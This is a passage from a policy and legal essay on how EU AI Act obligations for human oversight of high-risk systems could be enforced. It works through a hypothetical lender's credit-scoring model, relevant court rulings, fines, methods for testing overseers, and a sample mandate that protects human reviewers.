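Orders with deadlines may change more than small fines do. In 2026 the Danish authority ordered the municipality of Aalborg to correct its failures to delete personal data by 2 October. Ignoring such an order can lead to a fine or up to six months in prison, according to GRC Report's *Danish Regulator Orders Aalborg Municipality to Address Data Deletion Failures*. Allan Frank, a lawyer and IT security specialist who commented on the decision, said that when a data protection officer finds unlawful practices, management should document how it considered the problem and draw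 up a plan to fix it. This gives the officer's warning some weight, because an authority can later ask to see the plan. An authority could similarly order the lender to stop restoring refusals without written reasons, and then inspect the following month's files.

Inspections need staff, however. Datatilsynet's annual report, *Årsrapport for 2025*, counts 36 decisions that imposed sanctions or other corrective measures, down from 44 the year before. Datatilsynet attributes the fall to strained resources and the need to close cases faster. Complaints from individuals rose from 902 to 1,848, many of them written with AI tools. All but one of the authority's 55 inspections were in the public sector, so a private lender in Norway had little reason to expect an inspection unless somebody reported it.

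### Who would report a powerless overseer

The lender's employee is the person most likely to know that managers keep restoring refusals. Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to the market surveillance authority. That includes the employee, a colleague, a trade union and the freelancer.

The authority must take the complaint into account, but Article 85 does not entitle the person who complained to a decision. Under the GDPR, by contrast, complainants can take the authority to court if it does not deal with their complaint or leaves them without news for three months. But the GDPR's complaint procedure is only for people whose own data is at issue, so the employee could not use it to complain about the freelancer's data, although the freelancer could. Datatilsynet rejected 168 cases in 2025, for example because the complainant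 did not meet the GDPR's conditions or the subject was outside the authority's powers.

The freelancer can complain under both laws but has little evidence to support a complaint. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people seriously affected by certain high-risk decisions to an explanation of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. The lender could answer truthfully that the model recommended a refusal and a member of staff considered the file. The freelancer would probably not learn that this member of staff had approved the loan and been overruled. Good enforcement therefore depends on employees who are willing to speak. Datatilsynet received 2,010 anonymous tips in 2025, and such tips may matter more than formal complaints.

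### Which authority would investigate

The Act gives enforcement to national market surveillance authorities, and countries have organised them differently. Wiewiórowski (2026), in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, told members of the European Parliament that many early commentators had expected countries to choose their data protection authorities. Those commentators took as their model the EU's own institutions, against which Wiewiórowski enforces the Act as European Data Protection Supervisor. Many countries chose other bodies, but for some sensitive uses, including border management and justice, the Act requires a data protection authority or one that meets the same conditions.

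Article 74 normally makes the national financial supervisor responsible for checking the lender's scoring model. The supervisor already understands credit models and inspects lenders, but its main concern is whether the lender will get its money back. It may therefore worry more about a reviewer who approves too many loans than about one who never approves any.

Data protection authorities keep their existing powers wherever an AI system processes personal data. Wiewiórowski points out that this includes systems the AI Act does not class as high-risk. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask market surveillance authorities for information about Annex III systems. The freelancer's case could therefore interest a financial supervisor, a data protection authority and an equality body. They might learn more about the lender by cooperating, though each could also wait for another to act.

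Countries had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the date. Even a complete list would not show how many authorities have staff who can inspect a review desk. Wiewiórowski describes how his office has prepared. By March 2026 it had created a separate AI unit, moved and recruited staff, and mapped the systems that EU institutions use. It was still running a pilot to test whether it had the technical and human capacity for a full "regulatory sandbox", in which organisations test AI under supervision.

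### Fines under the AI Act and the missing claim

Under Article 99, a deployer that breaches Article 26 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This maximum is one and a half times the GDPR's for mistreating a DPO. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a small lender with a turnover of €40 million would risk at most €1.2 million. Each country decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so the gap in DPO enforcement may reappear for welfare offices and police forces.

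The Act does not expressly give overseers a right to sue. If the head of credit restores the refusal, the employee cannot sue under the Act to have the override respected or to get more time per file or compensation. The employee would have to rely on employment law, or on whistleblower protection if the lender retaliates after a report.

People harmed by a powerless overseer have slightly more options. Under the GDPR, the freelancer can claim compensation for damage caused by an unlawful automated decision. Bauer (2026) notes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have adjusted court procedure to the difficulty of proving what an AI system did. The new Product Liability Directive, which countries must write into national law by 9 December 2026, contains presumptions that help claimants and duties to disclose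 evidence. But it covers defective products that cause injury, property damage or loss of data. A worker injured by an AI-controlled press might use it against the manufacturer, but a freelancer who is refused a loan could not.

### How courts have judged the human's role

No court has yet decided what "authority" means in Article 26(2). But courts have had to decide whether a human's part in an automated decision was real, because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions.

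In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a claim by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that members of its risk team had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than a symbolic act, and treated the decisions as automated. The drivers were therefore entitled to information about how the system had reached the decisions.

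The ruling sensibly put the burden on Uber, because only Uber could say what its staff had read and considered. A court that took the same approach to the lender would not accept the employee's name on the refusal as enough. It would require the lender to show what the employee examined and what would have happened if the employee had disagreed.

In the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender had refused the loan. When the applicant asked about the score, SCHUFA disclosed only its general method and argued that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. If the score had counted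 as mere preparation, the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the agency would not have owed one and the lender would not have known how the agency calculated the score.

The test in the judgment is how much the result depends on the score in practice, which is easier to prove than a lack of authority. For example, the Polish employment counsellors' very low override rate would be good evidence of such dependence, regardless of why the rate was low.

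Both cases therefore help an authority or an applicant show that human review was not meaningful, but not why. The drivers and the loan applicant brought the cases, so they gave the reviewers no rights. The European Commission has taken a similar approach to classifying systems as high-risk. Bauer cites its 2026 draft guidelines, under which adding a person to the process does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot overturn the output in practice.

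### Checklists and tests

An authority applying Article 26(2) will have to go further than these courts and find out whether overseers can use their powers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes two ways to check this, at opposite ends of a range.

An auditor with a checklist confirms that the system has a stop button, and that the overseer has had training and has been told about automation bias. This check is cheap and gives the same result whoever does it. But the lender could tick every box and still restore every refusal, because the items describe what the lender provided rather than what happens afterwards. Longer lists do not solve the problem, since they have no obvious limit and could cover anything from an overseer's personal skills to the maximum length of a shift.

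In an empirical test, overseers supervise a system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. This measures the effectiveness of oversight directly, but it requires experts in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a result from a hospital may not apply to a bank. Someone must also decide how often to repeat the test, for instance after each software update or change of staff.

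The paper suggests using an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. This is a sensible way to save money, but a well-prepared lender will produce clear checklist results and so avoid the test. Warning signs from practice, such as a tip from a reviewer or a high rate of reversals, should therefore also trigger a test. The paper itself warns that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a deployer can always justify it afterwards.

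An authority can combine several kinds of evidence, each of which has a different weakness.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Override and stop logs | Whether overseers use their powers | Whether the others agreed with the system or were afraid to disagree |
| Records of reversals | Whether overrides last, and who undoes them | Mistakes that nobody tried to correct |
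| Review times | That careful review was impossible | Whether a slow review was careful |
| Planted mistakes | Whether reviewers notice errors and act on them | What managers do to real overrides |
| Private interviews | Informal bans, pressure and fear | How common these are |

Suppose an authority has the lender plant 50 wrong refusals in the queue and asks reviewers to record a confidential opinion on every file that week. They recognise 40 of the 50 as wrong but override only ten. The lender's records also show that managers reversed 30 of the last 50 overrides for real applicants and let 20 stand. The share of wrong refusals that end up corrected is then roughly:

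40/50 × 10/40 × 20/50 = 8%

Even if perfect training enabled reviewers to recognise every mistake, only 10% would be corrected. If reviewers instead overrode every mistake they already recognise and managers let those overrides stand, 80% would be corrected. The lender's problem is therefore authority rather than competence, which no single line of the table could establish.

Tests of this size can expose serious failures. Ten overrides out of 40 recognised mistakes is 25%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the true rate is very unlikely to be near 90%. To measure the rate to within five points, the authority would need about 290 recognised mistakes. The high cost of empirical testing is therefore mainly an obstacle in borderline cases, and an authority with few staff has little reason to start with those.

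People also behave better when they know someone is watching. Managers might leave overrides alone during the week of the test, so a good result is less convincing than a bad one. Older records and private interviews can help show whether that week was typical.

The records may not survive long enough. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, if they control them. Datatilsynet's file on Telenor has a 2021 case number, and the decision came in 2025. If an investigation of the lender took that long, most of the logs could be gone before it ended. Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law requires, which may help in the lender's case. The system's logs might also omit reversals, since a manager can restore a refusal in the letter-writing program without touching the scoring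 model.

The Act's testing powers are aimed at the AI system. If documents are not enough to establish a breach of fundamental rights, Article 77 lets a fundamental rights body ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of the system, but the article does not mention testing the people who oversee it. An authority could request a lender's cooperation or use its general powers of investigation, but the lender might challenge a test that occupies its reviewers for a week.

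### How large a penalty has to be

Whether a fine deters a lender depends on the chance of having to pay it as well as its size. Suppose that the small lender with a turnover of €40 million needs two reviewers but employs only one, and so saves €60,000 a year. Let *p* be the chance that an authority discovers and proves this in a given year, and *F* the fine. A lender that cares only about money will hire the second reviewer if:

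*p* × *F* > €60,000

If *p* is 2%, the fine has to exceed €3 million, but the Act's maximum for this lender is €1.2 million, so even the largest possible fine would be worth risking. A fine as large as the one Toyota Bank Polska received over its DPO would not quite deter the lender even if it were certain to be caught. The calculation exaggerates the problem, because real lenders also worry about their reputation and about orders to stop using a system. But a high maximum fine still achieves little if nobody inspects.

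Bauer's paper formally models human oversight and contractual penalties, rather than fines. In the model, a firm sells AI-assisted expert work and promises that a capable human oversees it. The client cannot see whether that human could catch an error. The firm can make its promise believable by agreeing to pay a sum *L* if the work fails, which an unprepared firm could not afford to do.

Let *v* be the value of the work and *θ* the chance that the client can prove a failure. The client gets full compensation on average only if:

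*L* ≥ *v* / *θ*

If clients can prove half of all failures, the firm must promise to pay twice the value of the work. The required sum rises further if the client's checking tool uses the same underlying AI model as the firm, because the tool may make the same mistakes and miss the failure. But a firm cannot credibly promise more money than it has or can cover with insurance, and courts may refuse to enforce a payment far above the actual loss.

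Under English law since 2015, a court can enforce such a payment unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer assumes that courts would accept keeping human oversight effective as a legitimate interest only if clients already pay for it. But clients will pay only if courts enforce large enough promises. The model's main result is that, in some legal systems, this circular dependence allows two stable outcomes. Either courts enforce large promises and clients can tell prepared firms from unprepared ones, or courts enforce only ordinary compensation and clients cannot. If insurers withdraw for long enough, the market can fall into the second outcome and stay there after they return.

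The proof checker Lean verified the core of this argument, so its conclusions follow from its assumptions. The assumptions are less secure, because Bauer set the main numbers from legal sources and earlier modelling rather than estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has accepted the maintenance of human capability as a legitimate interest. The paper discloses that Bauer runs a compliance consultancy. The freelancer has no contract that promises effective oversight, so the model cannot be used to work out how large a fine under Article 99 should be.

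In either setting, a breach that is hard to prove needs a larger penalty. A regulator can probably verify an overseer's real ability to intervene better than a client can, because it can demand records of reversals and question reviewers in private, which few clients could do. Bauer argues that a regulator can do no better than a client because both see only procedures, such as whether the overseer received training, but this seems too pessimistic. If records and private interviews raised the chance of proving a breach from 2% to 20%, the fine needed to deter the small lender would fall from €3 million to €300,000, well within the Act's limit.

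## What an enforceable mandate would contain

A lender can give its overseers authority without waiting for the AI Act. It can sign a mandate, a document that sets out their powers, resources, reporting line and protections, and make it part of their employment contracts. An overseer should then be able to rely on the mandate in an employment court, as they could on a promise about pay.

This sample mandate is for the small lender whose scoring system proposes 12,000 refusals a year. The lender has two full-time case reviewers, a trained deputy, and one system overseer who spends a day a week on the role. The time limits are illustrative.

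### A sample mandate

1. Override. A case reviewer may approve an application that the system proposes to refuse, within the lending limits that apply to automated approvals. The reviewer needs nobody's consent and gives one sentence of reasons. The lender sends no refusal until a reviewer has decided the file.
2. Reversal. Only a second reviewer with no stake in the number of refusals may reverse an override. That person reads the whole file and gives written reasons within two working days. Otherwise the override stands.
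3. Suspension. The system overseer may stop the system at once, for everyone or for one group of applicants. Within three working days the board hears the overseer and decides, with written reasons, whether the system may resume. If the board does not decide, the suspension continues.
4. Instructions and targets. The lender may set general lending criteria in writing. New criteria apply only to later applications, and they bind the scoring system too. Nobody may tell a reviewer how to decide a particular file, fix a minimum or maximum number of overrides, or link pay to the number of files, refusals or overrides. Nobody may tell the system overseer what to find or when to suspend.
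5. Time and staff. The lender provides an average of 15 minutes of reviewer time per proposed refusal in every month, and a deputy covers absences. The system overseer has one protected day a week, a deputy with the same powers, and a budget for outside advice.
6. Reporting. Reviewers report recurring faults to the system overseer, who answers in writing within five working days. The system overseer reports to the board every quarter and may address it at any time. The board answers a written warning within ten working days.
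7. Protection. The lender may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise disadvantage an overseer for a decision that had reasonable grounds at the time. If the overseer shows facts that suggest a link, the lender must prove that it had another reason. Only the board may remove the system overseer, who serves for four years.
8. Records. The lender records each proposed refusal, the reviewer's decision, the time taken, and any reversal with its author and reasons. It keeps these records for three years, and the system overseer holds a copy that managers cannot alter. An overseer in a dispute with the lender may obtain the relevant records without the applicants' names.

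Each clause of the mandate should name the person who must act on it. Otherwise the head of credit and the board can each say the duty was the other's.

| Clause | Who must act | Proof of compliance | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Override | Head of credit | Software permissions and a quarterly trial override | The lender withdraws the refusal and reopens the application |
| 2. Reversal | Second reviewer | Signed and dated reasons in the file | The override stands |
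| 3. Suspension | Board | Minutes and a written decision | The suspension continues |
| 4. Instructions and targets | Head of credit and team leaders | Written criteria, bonus plans and private interviews with reviewers | The instruction has no effect, and the system overseer reports it to the board |
| 5. Time and staff | Board | Monthly staff hours set against proposed refusals | The lender holds unreviewed refusals and tells applicants why they are waiting |
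| 6. Reporting | System overseer, then the board | Dated warnings and replies | The system overseer may take an unanswered warning to the regulator |
| 7. Protection | Board | Personnel files, and sample checks that cover every reviewer | The lender withdraws the measure and repays lost income |
| 8. Records | Head of IT | A monthly comparison of the logs with the letters sent | In a dispute, a missing record counts against the lender |

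Most of these consequences do not depend on a regulator noticing anything, so they are more useful than a large fine that authorities would rarely impose.

Clause 7 shifts the burden of proof when the facts look suspicious, rather than for a fixed period after an override. A reviewer probably overrides something every week, so a rule that applied for a year after each override would cover every dismissal.

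### One disputed loan

Suppose the freelancer asks to borrow €12,000 and scores two points below the cut-off. The reviewer spends 22 minutes on three years of bank statements, decides the income is irregular but steady, and approves the loan. The head of credit reasonably objects that a single client provides 60% of that income.

| Step | Without the mandate | With the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: the reviewer approves the loan | The software holds the override until the head of credit signs it | The override takes effect, and the lender withholds the money for two working days |
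| Tuesday: the head of credit objects | The head of credit restores the refusal without giving reasons, and the letter goes out at six | The head of credit sends the file and a written objection to the second reviewer |
| Wednesday: someone checks the objection | Nobody does | The second reviewer finds that the client's contract runs for two more years, and upholds the override |
| Thursday: the freelancer hears the result | The lender explains that a member of staff considered the file | The lender pays out the loan |
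| Later that month: the reviewer sees a third similar refusal | The reviewer confirms it, expecting to lose again | The reviewer reports the pattern, and the system overseer tests how the model treats freelancers |
| October: the client goes bankrupt | The lender has no loan to lose | The freelancer defaults, and the lender loses €9,000 |

In October the head of credit wants to cut the reviewer's bonus. Under clause 7, the reviewer can cite the client's default as the obvious reason for the cut, and the lender then has to prove a different one. The record shows that two people considered the risk and had a two-year contract to consult. The reviewer keeps the bonus, even though the head of credit turned out to be right about the client.

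The mandate costs the lender money on this loan, but perhaps not on similar loans overall. If nine in ten similar borrowers repay and each of those loans earns €1,500, ten loans bring in €13,500, while the one default loses €9,000. Without the mandate, the lender avoids that loss but never learns that the other nine borrowers would have repaid.

The second reviewer could also have agreed with the head of credit. The freelancer would then have received a refusal from someone who had read the file and had nothing to gain from the result.

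The second review is also the weakest part of the design. The lender has only two reviewers, who will judge each other's overrides for years and may uphold them to avoid conflict. The system overseer should therefore recheck a random sample of upheld overrides and show the results to the head of credit.

### Which laws could make it binding

A lender that profits from weak oversight has no reason to sign such a mandate, and the freelancer normally cannot enforce a contract between the lender and its staff. The law could impose the terms in several ways, but most would cover only some of the clauses.

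| Route | Clauses it could impose | Who could enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| Reading them into Article 26(2) | 1 and 3, and the core of 2, 4 and 5 | The market surveillance authority |
| Commission guidelines | None directly, but they could explain 1 to 6 | Nobody, though authorities and courts may follow them |
| Harmonised standards | The software functions behind 1, 3 and 8 | The market surveillance authority, mainly against the provider |
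| National employment law | 7, and the pay rules in 4 | The overseer, in an employment court |
| Collective or works agreement | 4, 5, 7 and 8, and the others if the employer agrees | The union or works council, and often the overseer |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | None, but the lender would have to describe its oversight | The market surveillance authority |
| Amending the Act | All eight, with some doubt about 7 | Whoever the amendment names |

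The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows how lawyers might approach a vague duty like the one in Article 26(2). It interprets part of a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose AI models using the code's wording and purpose, related law, proportionality, and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have real effect. *Effet utile* supports clauses 1 and 3, because "authority" means little if the overseer can neither override nor stop anything. Proportionality may limit what a court would demand of a small lender.

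The Platform Work Directive is a problem for clause 7. The EU's legislators expressly protected overseers in that directive in the same year they adopted the AI Act, so a lender can argue that they left this protection out of the Act on purpose. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) also finds that the Act lacks provisions on organisational oversight and on how long oversight should last. A court could decide that a reviewer whose overrides never stand lacks the "necessary authority", but it would be very unlikely to derive a two-day deadline or a four-year term from that phrase.

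#### Guidelines and standards in late 2026

Guidelines could supply some of that detail. The Commission released draft guidelines on high-risk AI on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, with separate guidelines to follow on the duties of providers and deployers. The Commission does not appear to have published a draft of those by early December. The amended Article 96 in the Official Journal of the European Union sets a date of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on overlaps with product law, but no date for guidelines on Article 26.

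When the guidelines come, they could state that a reviewer who needs the consent of a cost-conscious manager has no authority. They would have some influence on penalties, since under the amended Article 99 countries must take them into account when setting their penalty rules. The general-purpose AI code is a model for clause 5, because it has providers give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. But guidelines only interpret the law, so they cannot give a dismissed reviewer a new legal claim or shift the burden of proof.

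Harmonised standards are technical standards that the Commission requests and then lists in the Official Journal. The law presumes that a system built to such a standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Those requirements can include Article 14, which concerns the system's design, but not a lender's duty under Article 26(2).

The draft standard on human oversight is Part 3 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a European text. Its table of contents lists functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs, tests for automation bias, and overload. No heading covers pay, targets or dismissal. DIN describes the draft as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The public could comment until 7 October 2026. The logging part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which is relevant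 to clause 8, went out for comment in May. Neither draft creates a presumption of conformity until the standards bodies finish it and the Commission lists it.

The oversight draft also has a section on measures that deployers carry out, which could affect the lender indirectly. Providers must describe oversight measures in their instructions for use, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow those instructions. If a standard led providers to write "overrides need no prior approval" into their instructions, the lender would have to comply. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on providers to be strict with their own customers, as the leaked 2021 draft of the Act also did.

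A standard is therefore unlikely to be enough. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, calls technical compliance only a first level of conformity. The rest depends on an organisation's procedures and governance. When Corrêa and colleagues wrote, ISO, the international standards body, was developing guidelines on human oversight for every type of organisation. Those might suit deployers better, but they would be voluntary.

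Overseers and their unions may also find it hard to influence these texts. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in how standards organisations develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). DIN sells the oversight draft for at least €105.20.

#### Employment law and workplace agreements

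Clause 7 fits most naturally in national employment law. A country could ban adverse treatment of overseers, shift the burden of proof and let courts order reinstatement, and *Leistritz* suggests that EU law leaves room for this. Article 2(11) of the AI Act also permits national rules that protect workers better when employers use AI. Clause 3 is harder to impose through national law. The Act's preamble says that countries may not restrict the use of AI systems unless the Act authorises it, and a national rule on who can stop a credit model might be such a restriction. Protection would also differ between countries, as it already does for overseers at delivery platforms.

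Workplace agreements can be more detailed. In Germany, a works council has a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, including override logs. The council could consent to the logs only if the lender, as employer, promised not to use them for quotas or bonuses, and the agreement would bind the lender directly. The council probably could not force the lender to let reviewers override the model, though the lender could agree to it. Many small firms have no works council, and German works councils do not represent senior executives, who may include the system's overseer.

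#### The impact assessment and an amendment

Article 27 requires some deployers, including public bodies and lenders that use credit scoring, to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe how they will carry out human oversight and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The European Commission has put a draft questionnaire for the assessment out for comment (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

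The questionnaire could cover who can reverse an override and how many overrides they reversed last year. Levitina similarly proposes that data protection impact assessments cover reviewers' performance and the requirements they must meet. The amended Article 27 lets deployers reuse parts of those assessments, so a lender could do the work once.

But an assessment requires a lender to describe its oversight, not to improve it. A lender arguably complies with Article 27 even if its assessment says that the head of credit must sign every override. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million for breaches of Article 26 but not Article 27, so each country sets its own penalty for a missing or empty assessment.

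Amending the Act could go furthest. One sentence in Article 26 could require deployers to let overseers override or stop a system without the consent of those who gain from its output, and forbid punishing overseers who do so on reasonable grounds. A second sentence could shift the burden of proof.

Protecting overseers from dismissal faces a legal difficulty. The Act's main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which excludes provisions on "the rights and interests of employed persons". Legislators could answer that the protection is meant to make AI safer and affects employment only incidentally. The Court of Justice reasoned in a similar way about data protection officers in *Leistritz*, although the GDPR has a different legal basis. The Digital Services Act is a closer precedent, because it rests on Article 114 and still restricts the removal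 of a head of compliance.

Politics may be a greater obstacle. Legislators can change the Act quickly, as they showed by adopting the Digital Omnibus less than eight months after the Commission proposed it, but the purpose of that change was to reduce burdens on business. Guidelines on powers and staffing, along with national laws on dismissal, would cover most of the mandate without an amendment to the Act.

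### Can people do the job?

Even a binding mandate would do little good if people cannot do the oversight it protects. In 2022, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that they simply assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana et al., 2026) quotes his warning that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

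In Durham, England, for example, police used the HART system from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the system's recommendation. Their formal power may have made the tool easier to defend without improving it.

The sample mandate could have the same effect, because a lender with well-protected reviewers can more easily persuade a regulator that its model is safe and may then keep a poor model for longer. The mandate therefore needs a ninth clause that ties the use of the system to results. Twice a year, the system overseer would plant known mistakes in the queue. If reviewers corrected fewer than half of them in two tests in a row, the board would have to stop the system from proposing refusals until a new test showed an improvement. The test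 report would serve as proof of the results. If the board did nothing, staff would decide applications without seeing a score.

This answers only part of Green's objection. The threshold of half is arbitrary, and the lender's own employee runs the test. For decisions about custody or welfare, it would be safer to require evidence that oversight works before anyone uses the system.

Overrides can also make decisions less accurate. Wilson and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of over a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination was less accurate on decision tasks but did better on creative ones. It also tended to reduce performance where the AI was better than the people, and to improve it where the AI was not.

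A short calculation shows why a good model is hard to improve. As before, *e* is the share of refusals that are wrong, and *d* × *a* is the share of those that reviewers detect and correct. Let *f* be the share of correct refusals that they wrongly override. Reviewers make the decisions more accurate only if:

*e* × *d* × *a* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If 10% of refusals are wrong and reviewers reverse half of those, the reviewers do net harm once they also reverse more than about 5.6% of the correct refusals. If only 1% are wrong, the limit falls to about 0.5%. At the small lender, that limit would be 60 bad reversals a year, or little more than one a week.

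This is a strong reason to measure overrides but a weaker one to forbid them. The sample mandate does not call for more overrides, and its second reviews should catch some of the bad ones. The rechecked samples also give the lender an estimate of *f*. If *f* is too high, the lender could retrain the reviewers or focus them on files where they do better than the model, such as those with irregular incomes.

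Vaccaro and colleagues also used a strict benchmark, since a person with an AI system can do better than a person alone and still do worse than the AI. The formula treats all mistakes as equal. A bad approval may cost the lender thousands of euros, while a bad refusal costs it only some interest but may put the freelancer out of business. The board should decide in writing how to weigh the two, so that reviewers do not each have to guess.

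Oversight also has purposes other than accuracy. Corrêa and colleagues link it to accountability and to empathy, meaning attention to a person's circumstances. An applicant who missed payments during an illness may have a good case that the model's data do not show. Reviewers can disagree about that applicant without either being inaccurate.

### Cost, employers' freedom and paper roles

The small lender would pay about €148,000 a year for the mandate, assuming €120,000 for reviewers, €18,000 for the system overseer's time and €10,000 for outside advice. That is about €12 per proposed refusal. A firm with 200 refusals a year might pay €2,000 for review time and €3,000 for a share of an outside overseer, or €25 per refusal. Small deployers can fairly complain that the fixed costs are a greater burden for them.

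The amended Act requires the Commission to consider small firms' needs when it writes guidelines, and countries to consider those firms' economic viability when they impose penalties. It does not exempt small firms from Article 26(2), and an exemption would be a mistake. Most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, and a ten-person company with a scoring model can refuse 50,000 applicants. It would be fairer for the requirements to grow with the number of decisions a company makes. Companies of any size can follow the bans in clauses 4 and 7 at little cost, but only larger operations need their own system overseer.

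Employers could also object that the mandate takes away their freedom, preserved by Article 26(3), to organise their own resources. This objection is strongest against Clause 5, because a fixed 15 minutes per file determines how many reviewers a lender needs. The Commission's guidelines could avoid the conflict by treating the mandate as a default. A lender could choose another arrangement if it showed, with planted mistakes and records of reversals, that its reviewers still found errors and their overrides still stood. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers' other duties under EU and national law intact, so employers could not use it against an employment law that protects overseers.

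A mandate can also exist only on paper. Some DPOs have a reporting line on the organisation chart but no routine for using it, and a system overseer could end up the same way. Even with every document in order, the board might appoint someone close to retirement who has never contradicted it.

Clauses that take effect by default give some protection, because an override stands even if the system overseer is timid. The power to suspend the model is more likely to weaken, since years may pass without a reason to use it. The lender should hold a yearly drill in which the system overseer stops the model for half a day and staff decide applications by hand. If the board keeps postponing the drill, or nobody remembers how to read a file without a score, the power is not real. Letting employee representatives object to the board's choice of overseer would make it harder for the board to appoint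 someone compliant.

### Oversight from outside the deployer

All these safeguards still rely on people whom the lender pays. Green instead proposes moving the main check outside the organisation that uses the algorithm. A government agency would have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could adopt the system only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification and evidence. This would suit a welfare office better than a lender that updates its model every few months. But a financial supervisor could ask a lender for the results of a planted-mistake test before it first uses a new system.

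Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights could look for patterns that no single reviewer sees. Under the amended Article 77, they can request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the deployer where necessary and without undue delay. An equality body could then check whether managers reverse more overrides for women than for men. However, the article covers only documents created or maintained under the AI Act. A lender could argue that records of reversals kept under a private mandate fall outside the article, so the guidelines should treat them as part of the lender's duties under Article 26. Levitina sees the DPO as a link between internal governance and outside regulators, and the DPO could help these bodies find out which records exist.

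Individual disputes need a faster reviewer. EU consumer credit law already requires out-of-court procedures for disputes between lenders and consumers, but these begin after the refusal and can take months. Several small lenders could instead share a panel of outside second reviewers, which would also avoid having two colleagues judge each other's overrides. The panel would need secure access to the files and enough reviewers to answer within two working days. Each lender should pay the panel a flat annual fee, and the panel should assign the cases itself, so that no lender can favour the reviewer who reverses the most overrides.
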